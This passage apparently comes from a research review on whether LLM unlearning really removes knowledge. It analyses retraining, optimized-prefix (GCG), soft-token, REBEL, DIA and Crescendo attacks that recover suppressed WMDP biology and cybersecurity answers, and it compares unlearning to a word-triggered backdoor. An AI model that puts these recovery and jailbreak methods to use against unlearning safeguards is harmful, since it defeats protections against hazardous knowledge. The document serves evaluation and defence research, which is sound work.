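### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning on unrelated text may fail to recover knowledge that the model still has, while fine-tuning on the forget set may teach it that knowledge again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to train on the forgotten subject without giving the model the answers.

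They start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 and that the model had learned this instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In terms of mutual information, with $Y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, removal means

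$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

Nobody can compute how much of the unlearned information remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest, and apply the unlearning method to all of them. They then split the facts into two parts, retrain the model on the first part and test it on the second. Retraining should restore the model's answers on the second part if the method only suppressed them, but not if it removed the facts.

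Three of their datasets contained facts that Llama-3-8B had learned in its original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP filtered to remove questions that share information. They retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They compared RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

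Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy in every case. Deeb and Roger calculate this rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Unlike the recovery fraction, their rate does not subtract what the unlearned model could already do. If the original model scores 70% and retraining takes the unlearned model from 30% to 61.6%, their rate is 0.88 and the recovery fraction is 0.79. A model that stayed at 30% would still have a rate of 0.43. Even allowing for this, retraining restored most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed.

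A model could lose a connected story such as Harry Potter entirely and still relearn it quickly, because it keeps the related knowledge and needs only a few facts to fill the gap. This is much less plausible for unrelated dates, since learning the years of some events doesn't tell the model the years of the others.

Retraining did not recover the fourth dataset, random birthdays for made-up names that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning before they tried to remove them. In their first version, retraining seemed to recover these too, but a reviewer's comment led them to notice that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the recovery disappeared after they corrected the mistake.

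They also tested a model that certainly still contained the information. They taught it the birthdays by changing one set of layers, then applied gradient ascent only to other layers. The retraining attack recovered the birthdays, so it can find hidden birthdays at least sometimes. This makes its failure on the ordinary model better evidence of removal.

If so, current methods may be able to remove facts that a model learned recently and in isolation, but not facts from its original training. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU's facts about invented authors are of this kind. The warning is based on only one dataset of freshly taught facts, and its random birthdays may have been unusually easy to remove because nothing else in the model depended on them.

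### A suffix combined with fine-tuning

*POPS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a prompt attack with a tampering attack on models that take images as well as text. It tries to recover personal knowledge, such as the occupation or birthplace of someone in a portrait. The attacker has the unlearned model but neither the original model nor the forget set.

The attacker first trains a copy of the target model on profiles of people whom the target was not supposed to forget, makes the copy unlearn them, and optimizes a suffix on those profiles. The attacker then uses the suffix to ask the target about forgotten people, and fine-tunes the target on its own replies. The replies may be wrong, but the attacker hopes that even partly correct ones will strengthen what is left of the knowledge.

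The paper reports that the combined attack recovers 82% of the forgotten information. Its separate results for each half of the attack show where this comes from. These are for LLaVA-1.5-7B after gradient ascent:

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Recovery fraction | Fill in the blank (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.5 | – | 25.7 | – |
| Unlearned | 40.2 | 0 | 14.5 | 0 |
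| Fine-tuning alone | 41.2 | 0.30 | 15.0 | 0.04 |
| Suffix alone | 42.5 | 0.69 | 17.7 | 0.28 |
| Suffix and fine-tuning | 42.9 | 0.81 | 18.2 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on the true answers | 43.1 | 0.86 | 23.8 | 0.83 |

The suffix produced most of the gain in multiple-choice score, and fine-tuning added only 0.4 points. The WMDP experiments showed the opposite pattern, probably because the model here trained on its own uncertain replies, while Łucki and colleagues trained on real text.

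The 82% is also a share of a very small loss. Unlearning had lowered the multiple-choice score by only 3.3 points, and the attack restored 2.7 of them. Fill-in-the-blank questions leave more room for a difference because guessing rarely works on them. On those questions, the combined attack recovered a third of what was lost, while an attacker who already had the true answers and trained on them recovered 83%.

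The suffix also improved answers about people in the retain set, whose profiles gradient ascent had damaged too. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, it raised the score by 3.2 points for them and 3.1 points for the forgotten people. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that their suffixes stimulate knowledge of retained people as well. The attack may mostly repair general damage from the edit, including damage to the forgotten profiles.

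## Whether a higher score shows that the knowledge was still there

Anyone who infers from a higher score that the model kept the knowledge is assuming that the attack supplied none of the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) dispute this assumption in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that a long prefix may carry information about the test into the model, so that part of the higher score comes from the prefix instead of the weights. They also argue that current tests can make unlearning look either less or more effective than it is.

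### How much a prefix could contain

Feng and colleagues' main example is the prefix that raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%. Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each token can hold up to $\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 15 bits, and a prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits. They multiply this by about 1,300 questions and by an accuracy of 55%, which gives 1,430 bits. Because this is less than 1,500, they conclude that the prefix may already hold enough information to produce the correct answers.

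The 1,430 bits are an overestimate, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right with no information at all. Information theory has a formula that allows for guessing, although Feng and colleagues don't use it. If all four options are equally likely to be correct, a model that knows nothing needs at least

$$R(a) = 2 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3, \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a),$$

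bits per question to reach the accuracy $a$. The 2 is the information that fully settles one answer. The other two terms subtract what can stay unsettled, namely whether the model's choice is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other three options is correct. $R$ is 0 at 25% accuracy and 2 at 100%. At 53.9% it is about 0.27, which makes roughly 350 bits for all 1,273 questions.

By this calculation, the prefix could hold more than four times the information it would need. The argument from capacity is therefore stronger than Feng and colleagues suggest, and capacity alone can't rule out injection.

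Even a prefix with room for an answer key won't contain one unless the search had access to the answers. The search used six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The loss did not depend on the other 1,267 questions, so encoding their answers in the prefix would not have lowered the loss.

The other answers could conceivably have come from the original model, since its weights encode many of them and the search used its activations for comparison. But the comparison covered only the six questions, so the activations would have had to contain information about the answers to unrelated questions, and the search would have had to pick up that information without any reward.

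If Łucki and colleagues picked the best of their 24 finished prefixes by its score on the whole test, the full answer key also influenced that choice. But picking one of 24 conveys at most 4.6 bits about the answers. Adding the 12 bits from the six questions gives at most 16.6 bits, far short of 350.

### A prefix from a model that had memorized the test

Feng and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not undergone unlearning. They trained a copy of it on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, largely memorizing the test. They then used seven questions to optimize an enhanced GCG prefix on this copy. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that optimizing a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set.

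The gain of 13.9 points is about 177 more correct answers, although the search used only seven questions. By the formula above, a score of 39.9% corresponds to about 100 bits of information about the answers, and 53.8% to nearly 350. If the ordinary model's choices had reflected all the knowledge it contained, the prefix would have had to supply the other 250 bits or so, but the answers to seven questions contain only 14 bits.

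It is more likely that the ordinary model had knowledge that its score of 39.9% didn't reflect. A model with only a billion parameters may handle the multiple-choice format badly, and training on the test would have taught the copy the format along with the answers. A prefix optimized on the copy could then have helped the ordinary model with the format.

To test whether the prefix transmits memorized answers or only helps the model use what it knows, the researchers could train the copy on a false answer key, with the correct letters replaced at random, and repeat the search. If the prefix transmits answers, the ordinary model should agree with the false key more often than chance. Otherwise, agreement should stay near chance.

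Even without injection, recovery rates can be too high, because the prefix in this experiment raised the score of a model that had lost no knowledge. If the prefix used against RMU also raised the original Zephyr-7B's score by 13.9 points, from 64.4% to 78.3%, the recovery fraction would be $(53.9-29.9)/(78.3-29.9)$, or about 0.50 instead of 0.70. The correction is probably smaller for a larger model, such as the one in Che and colleagues' control, which gained five points.

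### Attacks that start with the answer

Injection is a much more serious problem when the attacker optimizes the input towards the very answer that the test is looking for. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* examines this case with embedding-space attacks on TOFU's invented authors. For each question, the researchers optimized vectors until the model produced the known answer, and counted how many vectors this took. They compared three kinds of Llama-2 model:

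| Llama-2 model | Average number of vectors |
|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 |

The results showed no statistically significant difference between any two models. The attack extracted facts about the invented authors as easily from a model that had never been trained on them as from one that had, so its success is not evidence of what the weights hold.

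Optimized vectors can also carry far more information than text. The researchers built their random strings from 94 different characters, so the 150 characters that a single vector could elicit amount to about 980 bits, compared with at most 15 bits for a real token. With ten vectors, they elicited strings of 400 characters.

Prompts in ordinary language can also give the target model the answer. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) have a second language model rewrite each question over several rounds. They give this second model the correct answer and keep the rewrites that raise the probability the target model assigns to that answer. The attack succeeded on up to 93% of 100 WMDP biology questions, depending on the unlearning method.

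Unlike enhanced GCG, a search like this has a separate prompt for every question and a source for every answer. The answer to a four-option question takes only 2 bits, so even a slight hint can be enough to convey it. The attack also gets many attempts. For the model with the 93% result, drawing 1,000 random replies per question without refining the prompt already raised the success rate from 32% to 66%.

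Diamant and colleagues found hints to the answer when they tried PAIR, another attack in which a language model writes the prompts. In some cases, the attacking model stated the answer in its introduction to the question. They solved this by having the judging step check whether the reply only repeated a fact from the prompt. Other clues were indirect. In one example, the introduction described the process that the correct option referred to without naming the option. The researchers found no reliable way to exclude indirect clues and left PAIR out of their final evaluation.

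Che and colleagues used a universal version of PAIR, which leaves much less room for clues because a single introduction can't describe the correct option for each of 1,273 questions.

To limit such effects, Feng and colleagues propose a rule called minimal information injection: a test should add as little information to the unlearned model as possible. They recommend that researchers disclose an "injection budget" and hold every attacker to the same limit. They admit that their own measures, such as counting the bits available to the attacker, are rough.

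Limiting how much the attacker can learn about the tested answers during the search would make more sense than limiting only the length of the prompt. A length limit alone would miss the main risk, which is that the prompt supplies the answers. A universal prefix of 100 tokens can hold 1,500 bits, but in the attack on RMU the attacker had only a few bits of information about the answers to put in it. A ten-token hint can hold a tenth as much, yet it can give away the whole answer to the question it was written for.

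### Help with the subject or with the letters

A prefix that contains no answers can still raise the score. It might steer the model toward biology or correct a tendency to choose the same letter.

Some results from Diamant and colleagues bear on the first possibility. They preceded each WMDP biology question with solved multiple-choice questions from WMDP itself, from a set of harmless questions on neighboring topics, or from school and college biology. The original models hardly benefited. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell slightly, from 65.9% to between 63.6% and 65.0%, and Llama-3-8B's stayed within two points of its usual 69.1%. Of the ten unlearned models, only the two unlearned with ELM improved, one of them from 26.6% to 55.8%.

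This makes it less likely that the optimized prefix raises the score by reminding the model of the subject. But solved biology questions are a poor test of this for RMU, because their vocabulary can trigger the noise before the model reaches the question. A prefix without such words might still provide useful context. A better control would be to optimize a prefix on questions about an unrelated subject and test whether it raises the WMDP score as much.

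The same experiment suggests that some unlearned models choose one letter almost every time. When solved questions were placed before the test question, several models scored exactly 24.67% or 24.74%, which is 314 or 315 correct answers out of 1,273. If the models had guessed separately on each question, their scores would have varied by about 15 answers from one model to the next. The most likely explanation is that they all chose the same letter, which is correct for about 314 questions.

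Correcting a habit such as always answering A can raise accuracy a great deal, but only if the model has some knowledge. Suppose a model ranks the correct option first on half of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. If unlearning adds a large constant to the model's score for the letter A, the model always answers A and gets about 25%. A prefix that cancels the constant brings accuracy back to 62.5%. If the model knew nothing, cancelling the constant would make it choose other letters, but its accuracy would stay near 25%.

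A bias towards one letter is therefore a form of suppression, and a large gain from correcting it is evidence that the model can still distinguish between the options. It may do so partly from clues in their wording, so it helps to know what a model without the knowledge would score. Researchers can also check for the bias directly by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. If the model still has the knowledge, its choice should move with the correct option to the new letter.

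### The same problem in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can more obviously add knowledge than an optimized prompt can, and researchers have tried to avoid this by training on the retain set. Feng and colleagues tested whether this precaution is enough. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, so its training data couldn't have included them. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose significantly.

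Feng and colleagues attribute this rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark, which let a model improve on the forget set after training on the retain set. A researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have taken it for recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues expected no improvement, reasoning that each question concerns a different person, but their set has ten questions per author. Unless they kept each author's questions together when they divided the set, the model had already trained on questions about some of the authors it was tested on.

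The format of the fine-tuning data also affected recovery. They took one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on running text, then fine-tuned each on retain-set material in both formats. Recovery usually took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore underestimate how much knowledge fine-tuning can recover.

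The objection is weaker for the RMU models that regained accuracy after training on school arithmetic or after losing some of their weights, since neither change could have supplied hidden clues about viruses. Most of the regained accuracy must come from something these models already had.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

All the WMDP recovery rates so far come from the model's choice among four letters. Feng and colleagues compare two ways of scoring the same question. If $q$ is the question and $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the texts of the options, the two methods select

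$$\underset{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\; p(\ell \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_4) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underset{a_j}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|a_j|}\log p(a_j \mid q).$$

The left-hand method is the usual one. In the right-hand method, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. Dividing by the number of tokens, $|a_j|$, keeps long options from scoring lower just because they are long.

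The prefix raised accuracy to 53.9% when scoring used answer letters, but accuracy was only 26.3% on the answers the model wrote itself. The paper concludes that the attack may overstate what the model knows by improving only its multiple-choice score.

The size of this gap depends on how the written answers were scored, and the paper's descriptions of the scoring differ. The main text refers to open-ended replies, while the caption of the results refers to "maximum text generation", which sounds more like the right-hand formula. With that formula, a model without the knowledge would score about 25%, so 26.3% would mean that almost nothing had come back. In an open-ended test, guessing rarely succeeds, so 26.3% would mean that the model could state the answer to about a quarter of the questions. The two results would then be much closer, because the letter score of 53.9%, corrected for guessing,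 corresponds to knowing 38.5% of the answers.

Similarly, fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when the score was based on the options' letters, but not when it was based on their text, especially for the NPO models. As with the prefix attack on NPO described earlier, a little training may restore the model's ability to choose the right letter without restoring much else.

Feng and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, that tests should reflect how people will use the model. They want researchers to report how much of the information leaks in each format, since a model that can still produce it in any format has not unlearned it.

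They also recommend the adversarial compression ratio, a measure of memorization that limits what a prompt can inject. It divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{\min\{|x| : M(x) = y\}}.$$

Here $M(x)$ is the most probable reply of the model $M$ to the prompt $x$, and $|\cdot|$ is the length in tokens. If the ratio is well above 1, the prompt was probably too short to spell out the text, so much of the text must have come from the model. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can encode a fact without having memorized a particular wording of it.

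On the first 100 biology questions, the median ratio for written answers was 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.25 for the RMU model and 1.58 for the NPO model. On the chemistry questions, which neither unlearned model had been trained to forget, it was 1.67 for both the original and the RMU model. By this measure, RMU made the biology answers harder to extract but not the chemistry answers. Even so, prompts shorter than the answers still produced at least half of the tested biology answers.

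The ranking of the two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, changed with the answer format. An attack counted as successful if a short enough suffix produced the correct answer. When the model chose among four letters, both methods reduced the success rate only slightly. When the correct letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both reduced it a lot. For written answers, RMU reduced the success rate and NPO increased it.

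The small reduction for the four answer letters isn't good evidence that the models had kept the knowledge. The researchers optimized a separate five-token suffix for each question, with the known correct answer as the target. Five tokens can hold about 75 bits and the answer needs only 2, so the suffix itself could have supplied the answer.

### Whether the recovered answers are real

Łucki and colleagues noticed that they could fairly easily find a prefix that made the RMU model give coherent, plausible answers, but these were often wrong. To examine this, they took the 24 prefixes they had optimized on the model, had it generate 50 tokens after each WMDP question, and measured the perplexity of the replies with the original model. A reply has low perplexity when the original model assigns high probability to its tokens, whether or not the reply is true.

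Among prefixes with accuracies below 40%, those with higher accuracy tended to produce more fluent replies. Above 40%, this relationship no longer held. In the chat format, the most accurate prefixes didn't produce the most fluent replies, and the prefixes that did varied widely in accuracy. Without the chat markers, fluency stopped improving once accuracy reached a certain level. The reverse test, which measured how probable the original model's answers were under the RMU model with each prefix, showed similar patterns.

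So fluency and accuracy need to be measured separately. Łucki and colleagues warn against judging a jailbreak by looking for agreeable phrases or by asking another language model, because both methods may count a confident but incorrect reply as a success. They don't report how many of the fluent replies were wrong. Accuracy doesn't guarantee fluency either, since a prefix may restore the correct multiple-choice letter while the text remains unreadable.

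The small 2026 experiment with school arithmetic includes such figures, but for an attack on the activations rather than a prefix. The researcher removed a direction from the activations of an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which raised its biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, and did the same with a variant of RMU. They then read what the models wrote and judged whether it supported the correct answers the models had chosen. The table gives the results in percent.

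| Correct answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct before and after | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| Variant, newly correct | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| Variant, correct before and after | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers had reasoning that supported them. The samples were small, and the percentages are all consistent with groups of 30 replies. If that was the size, each figure has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the difference between the newly correct answers and those that were correct all along is uncertain.

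We would also expect guessing to produce some unsupported answers. A model that scores 53.9% on four-option questions knows about 38.5% of the answers and guesses another 15.4% correctly, so about 29% of its correct answers are lucky. The other 71% should have sound reasoning behind them, but the researcher found it in 40%. The shortfall is too large to be due to the small sample alone.

By the usual calculation, removing the direction recovered 57% of the accuracy that this RMU model had lost. Multiplying this by the 40% that had support would understate the recovery, because the 57% already corrects for lucky guesses. Multiplying instead by 40/71, because only 71% should have had support, gives about 32%. Even this may underestimate what the weights still encode, because the model's text was contradictory or incoherent for 37% of the answers it had chosen correctly both times, compared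 with about 7% for the original model.

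## The 2026 retest with WMDP++

In August 2026, Diamant and colleagues tried enhanced GCG on five unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, as part of WMDP++, their extension of the WMDP benchmark. WMDP++ measures a model's accuracy both under attack and normally, and adds harmless questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. RMU resisted the attack much better than NPO, whereas Łucki and colleagues had recovered more hazardous knowledge from RMU than from NPO in 2024. Both groups attacked the same public RMU model.

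### Five methods and three attacks

The other three methods were simNPO, OrthoGrad and ELM. simNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model during training. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would also affect the retain set. ELM trains the model to answer like a novice.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the simNPO loss as the first expression below. The second is the same loss in a form that is easier to compare with NPO:

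$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\,\bar{p}^{\,\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $\bar{p} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean probability per token. Instead of $\bar{p}$, NPO uses the ratio $r$ of the answer's new probability to its original probability. NPO therefore stops lowering an answer's probability once it is far below the original, while simNPO stops once the average probability per token is low, regardless of the original.

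OrthoGrad works on the gradient instead of the loss. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient for the forget set, and the perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{q}_1, \dots, \mathbf{q}_k$ span the gradients of a small retain set, then the method trains with

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{q}_i.$$

A small step along $\mathbf{g}'$ hardly changes the loss on those retain-set examples. Ethan Fetaya, one of the retest's three authors, also co-wrote OrthoGrad, but the results don't favor OrthoGrad.

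The group tested every method on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. For Zephyr-7B they downloaded public models for all methods except OrthoGrad. For Llama-3-8B they trained every model except the ELM one themselves, and chose the training settings that lowered the WMDP score most for the least loss on MMLU.

Besides enhanced GCG, the retest included two conversational attacks, which need no access to the weights. DIA starts with a fixed dialogue in which the model appears to have promised to comply with anything, then asks the question. Crescendo approaches the question gradually over several turns. As in the earlier WMDP experiments, the most probable of the four letters counted as the model's answer.

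### Accuracy under attack

The table gives the biology results in percent and the recovery fractions for enhanced GCG calculated from them. The last column is for the new harmless questions.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | With GCG prefix | Recovery fraction | MMLU | Related harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1 | – | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0.07 | 40.2 | 26 |
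| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 0.44 | 53.9 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 0.62 | 49.0 | 36 |
| Llama-3-8B | simNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 0.79 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 0.84 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9 | – | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 0.14 | 57.6 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 26.6 | 49.3 | 0.58 | 52.8 | 28 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 0.65 | 42.3 | 26 |
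| Zephyr-7B | simNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | −0.21 | 47.4 | 67 |
| Zephyr-7B | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 0.47 | 52.7 | 36 |

Before the attack, the RMU, simNPO and OrthoGrad versions of Llama-3-8B scored within three points of one another. The prefix recovered 84% of the lost accuracy from OrthoGrad and 79% from simNPO, but only 7% from RMU. The ordinary WMDP score did not show this difference, which is the main reason Diamant and colleagues want benchmarks to include attacks.

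The 2026 retest doesn't report how the original models score with a prefix. The 2024 results lack this control too, and without it these fractions may be somewhat too high.

The cybersecurity results for Llama-3-8B look similar. The recovery fraction was 0.73 for OrthoGrad, 0.67 for NPO, 0.66 for simNPO and 0.19 for ELM. The prefix left RMU's score almost unchanged at 26.5%, but the RMU model for cybersecurity scored only 23.0% on MMLU, no better than guessing. It had lost its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so its resistance to the attack is not evidence about cybersecurity knowledge in particular.

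The two conversational attacks, DIA and Crescendo, mostly failed. All five Llama models scored between 24.7% and 25.9% on biology under both, and some had scored higher without any attack. Both attacks come from work on refusals, where it helps to get the model to agree, but the prefilling test on RMU had already shown that agreement doesn't help when the model produces noise. The long dialogues may even have lowered scores by adding more words that trigger the suppression.

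Crescendo did work on the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, where it raised the biology score to 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for enhanced GCG. Its recovery fraction was 0.70, and anyone can type the attack into a chat window. Solved school and college biology questions had raised the same model's score to 55.8%, slightly higher than either attack did. Diamant and colleagues summarize each model by its highest score under the three attacks, which leaves out the result from solved questions.

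The other exception is the simNPO version of Zephyr-7B, whose score fell from 45.6% to 41.4% with the prefix.

### The same RMU model, two different scores

On the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, enhanced GCG reached 53.9% in 2024 and 36.4% in 2026, a gap of about 223 questions. On the cybersecurity questions, the 2024 prefix raised the RMU model's score by 7.6 points, compared with 0.6 for the 2026 prefix.

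Between those two tests, a third group, Dang and colleagues, ran the attack on several models of their own choice. Some of them had also worked on the gradient explanation of GCG's first failure. The original model in their comparison scored 64.5% in biology, which suggests that it was also Zephyr-7B. The table shows biology accuracy before and after each group's attack, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

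| Group | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 29.9 → 53.9 (0.70) | 29.5 → 46.0 (0.47) |
| Dang and colleagues | 28.0 → 27.4 (−0.02) | 28.8 → 34.5 (0.16) |
| Diamant and colleagues | 31.7 → 36.4 (0.14) | 25.3 → 51.7 (0.65) |

The NPO results come from different models. Łucki and colleagues trained their own, which kept an MMLU score of 52.1%. Diamant and colleagues used a public model that scored 42.3%, released by the group that also published the simNPO model. Dang and colleagues used a version with a different retain term. NPO's higher recovery in 2026 therefore doesn't contradict the 2024 result.

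For RMU, the first and last rows do conflict. Both groups name the same model download and score answers the same way, so neither the model nor the scoring rule can explain the gap. Even without an attack, their scores differ by 1.8 points for this model and 1.5 for the original model. Identical weights should give nearly identical answers to identical prompts, so the groups probably worded or formatted the questions slightly differently. The differences without an attack are far too small to explain the 17.5-point gap by themselves.

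#### Settings

The two searches differed in at least one setting. Enhanced GCG builds on a method that includes a fluency term, which penalizes strings that read unnaturally. Łucki and colleagues dropped this term because they did not need readable prefixes, while Diamant and colleagues list a weight for it. A search that must also keep its text fluent has fewer strings to choose from, so it may match the original model's activations less closely.

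A second possible difference would affect only RMU. In 2024 the attack on RMU had two special adjustments. It compared activations over the question as well as the reply, and it gave earlier tokens more weight. Diamant and colleagues used the published code, but they describe one configuration for all methods and don't mention these adjustments, so it is unclear whether they left them out. Without the adjustments, the loss covers only tokens that come after the noise has started, which would fit the attack doing well against NPO and badly against RMU.

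#### Luck and selection

The result of such a search also depends on chance. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2, each optimized on a single harmful request. Most worked on more than 2% of other requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The paper used ordinary GCG against refusals, but its results show how much strings from the same procedure can differ.

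Scores also varied among prefixes for the RMU model. Some of the 24 that Łucki and colleagues describe scored below 40%. A result of 36.4% is therefore not unusual for this attack on this model, even when the group that designed the attack runs it.

The reported score then depends on how many prefixes a group tries before it reports the best one. Suppose that one search in four finds a prefix that scores above 50%. A single search would miss 75% of the time, but the chance that 24 searches all miss is $0.75^{24}$, or about 0.1%. Diamant and colleagues ran the attack in two stages because it is sensitive to the starting point, but they don't give the number of runs or prefixes behind each score.

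The chat format may also have contributed. One of the 2024 prefixes worked well only with the chat markers. Diamant and colleagues report only one score for each model, so they could have missed a prefix like that.

The papers can't separate these causes. Separating them would require running both configurations many times on the public RMU model, testing every prefix in both formats, and publishing all the scores, not just the best.

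#### What both results are compatible with

The two scores don't contradict each other as statements about the model. If $A(a)$ is the accuracy with the prefix $a$, the model's vulnerability to prefixes is the highest value that $A$ can take. A search that ends with the prefix $\hat{a}$ only provides a lower limit:

$$\max_a A(a) \;\ge\; A(\hat{a}).$$

The 2026 search showed that the maximum is at least 36.4%, which doesn't weaken the 2024 finding that it is at least 53.9%. But the lower result suggests that good prefixes for RMU are hard to find, which is useful to a company estimating how much effort an attack would take.

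The inequality also makes rankings unreliable. When researchers run one search for each method, a low score can mean that the method is strong or that the search went badly. For example, Dang and colleagues attacked models unlearned with RMU and with Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales the noise to the size of the text's original activations. With the prefix attack, the two models scored 27.4% and 41.3%, which makes the variant look much weaker. But removing directions from the activations gave 61.2% and 61.4%, and deleting selected weights gave 53.9% and 53.1%. By these measures the two models retained about the same amount of knowledge, so the 14-point difference in the prefix results does not indicate how much their weights encode.

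### Damage to related harmless knowledge

The new questions in WMDP++ test whether unlearning a hazardous subject also damages closely related harmless knowledge. MMLU is too broad for this, because few of its questions are close to the hazardous subjects. GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP questions into 25 topics for each domain and wrote four harmless questions per topic, which gave 100 each for biology and cybersecurity. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology questions, because checking them would have taken too much of a specialist's time.

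The questions were meant to be at doctoral level, but they were easy for the original models. Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly, although it scored only 74.7% on the school and college biology questions in MMLU. Perhaps the wrong options are easy to spot, which often happens when a language model writes multiple-choice questions. The set can still show damage, since unlearning caused any drop from nearly 100%, but it is a poor measure of how much expert knowledge a model has kept.

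The public RMU model lost one point on MMLU and three on school and college biology, but 51 points on the new questions. The Llama version of RMU scored 26%, the level of guessing. With 100 questions the standard error is four to five points, so small differences between methods mean little, but drops of 50 or 70 points are far larger than that. In biology no method kept more than 67%, and the best one, simNPO on Zephyr-7B, had also unlearned the least. In cybersecurity the best score was 77%, for NPO on Llama-3-8B, which had unlearned the least of the Llama models.

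At least some of this harmless knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. When Diamant and colleagues placed harmless questions with their answers before each test question, the score of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B rose from 28% to 93%. Using WMDP questions with their answers instead raised it to 77%. The examples may have revealed a few test answers, since the set has four questions on each topic, but they are very unlikely to have taught the model so many.

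The same examples lowered other models' scores. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B fell from 47% to 25%, and the simNPO version from 67% to 25%, which is the level of guessing. Both models still encoded what they had needed for their earlier scores, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. For RMU, biology terms in the examples had probably triggered the noise.

A single word from the forget set can make an unlearned model less accurate on ordinary questions. Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in WMDP's forget set. The new option should have been easy to reject, but compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19% for RMU and by an average of 43% for six methods based on NPO, simNPO and DPO. Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor, or trojan, although the triggers here are ordinary words from the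 forget set that nobody planted on purpose.

This matters to a company that serves the unlearned model to the public, because a student or a nurse may use such words in a harmless question. It also makes low WMDP scores harder to interpret, since questions about viruses contain many such words.

### Why RMU's low score is not proof of removal

Diamant and colleagues correctly assume that no method should be able to recover something a model has truly unlearned, so a successful recovery rules out removal. But they write that RMU on Llama-3-8B "maintains robust erasure" because its score stayed at 28.1%. This reverses the principle, since a failed recovery would show removal only if the attack always succeeded when the knowledge was there.

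Their own results include an attack that failed even though the model still had the knowledge. The simNPO version of Zephyr-7B answers 45.6% of the biology questions correctly without the prefix and 41.4% with it, so the search didn't even recover everything the model gives when asked plainly. A researcher who knew only the lower score would have underestimated what the weights encode.

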